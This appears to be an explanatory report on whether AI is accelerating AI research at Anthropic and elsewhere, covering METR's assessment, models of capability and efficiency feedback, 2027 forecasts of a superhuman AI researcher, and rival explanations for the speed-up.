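METR published its assessment seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and the assessment's central figures do not put Anthropic above the threshold. Suppose AI had no effect on the pace of software progress in October 2025 and made it 2.3 times as fast a year later. If λ is 1, AI would have multiplied research effort by at least 2.3. According to dprkay, the index was rising by about 29 points a year by then, so the gain in research effort would be ln 2.3 ÷ 29, or about 3 percent per point.

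The true figure is higher, because some of the extra effort only offset the rising difficulty of further improvements. Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency originally tripled each year, and the pace rose steadily. Effort then had to double again to offset the rising difficulty. On these assumptions, the gain is about 5 percent per point, a third of what self-sustaining acceleration would need if r were 1.

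An average over the year could hide a steep recent rise. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that each recent index point must have added more to research productivity than the one before. The staff's own estimates don't clearly show this. They rose from 4× in April to 12× in the autumn, while the index gained perhaps 15 points. That threefold rise is about 8 percent a point (3^(1/15) ≈ 1.08), close to the earlier 9 percent. But if Redwood Research was right to doubt the April figure and the true gain was then only 1.5×, the rise to 12× is about 15 percent a point.

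Davidson now thinks each link in the feedback loop is stronger than he had believed: better models add much more to research labour, that labour adds somewhat more to research effort, and that effort adds a little more to capability. He has moved strongly towards expecting AI to do all AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate after that, which he says is still uncertain.

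### Efficiency and capability

Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes AI by one capability score, so a better model is interchangeable with more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His October 2026 alternative separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks.

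Suppose a company has 100 human researchers, and its inference compute can do the work of 300 more. With Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one research task substitutes for another, the company's total research capacity, measured in researchers, is:

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute worth 300 researchers | 315 | 400 |
| Compute worth 3,000 researchers | 500 | 2,810 |

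Raising efficiency tenfold without adding new capabilities increases capacity only from 315 to 500. No efficiency gain could raise it past about 590, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Raising capability alone increases capacity to 400, the total number of human and AI researchers. Beyond that, automating more tasks only divides the same compute among more of them. Making both improvements increases capacity almost ninefold.

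For this reason, the model has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. Each compares one kind of progress with the growth of research labour, and both results must exceed 1. For efficiency, the result is Tadepalli's estimated return of 1.07.

The capability result comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond a given horizon. Each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. After attributing 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and allowing for substitution between tasks, he gets 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

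Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Efficiency growth alone was too slow in 37 percent, capability growth alone was too slow in 7 percent, and both were too slow in the remaining 7 percent.

He warns that the 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges he chose, not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, most of which dates from before AI did much research. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute, and a shortage of either would lower the share. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic would probably narrow the range more than any other number, but Anthropic redacted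 them.

### Forecasts of an acceleration in 2027

Cotra gives the simplest argument for expecting much faster progress. If AI already lets researchers do nearly a year's work in a month, better AI will soon let them do it in less, and each improvement will bring the next one sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In its securities filing, Anthropic says only that it may pass it imminently.

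The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. All of the forecasters in the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

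| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research productivity per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
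| Staff estimates of their own speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These dates agree well, but they mostly come from the same year of data at one company. The earliest also relies on unusual simulation runs. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7× in November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure discards nearly all of them, and the rest may be right about November for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May, the forecast moved later. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

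Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress this year. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

AI doing research may not have much to do with the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's could also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

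METR agrees that something other than AI labour probably helped to start the acceleration, but disagrees about what sustains it. Its reasons are redacted. Future data could distinguish between the two explanations. Scores should continue along the new, steeper line if reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, whereas the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve if AI's own research is the cause.

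Another possibility is that Anthropic simply trained a much larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier above the Opus models, and suggests that its jump in capability might be temporary because it came from above-trend compute. METR's finding is evidence against this explanation for the whole year's speed-up, because METR staff saw the training compute figures and are confident that they do not account for it.

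The jump may also look larger on Anthropic's index than on public tests because Anthropic calculates its index partly from internal benchmarks, which it may have optimized its models for. The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the scale and converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public index, using an earlier Claude Opus model as a common reference. METR's estimate falls from 1.9× to 1.4× when it includes models from all developers. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If 1.4× is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI has made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. At an exponent of one-third, that would take about four times the labour.

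Results on research tasks are mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues compare the tests that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview with those that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems. An optimization problem gives a clear score after every attempt, which AI systems need in order to improve by trial and error, but much of the work on a frontier model gives no such score. METR reports that AI working on its own still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

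AI research could accelerate in some areas and stall in others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, while broader abilities that depend on scarce data lag behind. METR's measure would miss this, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.
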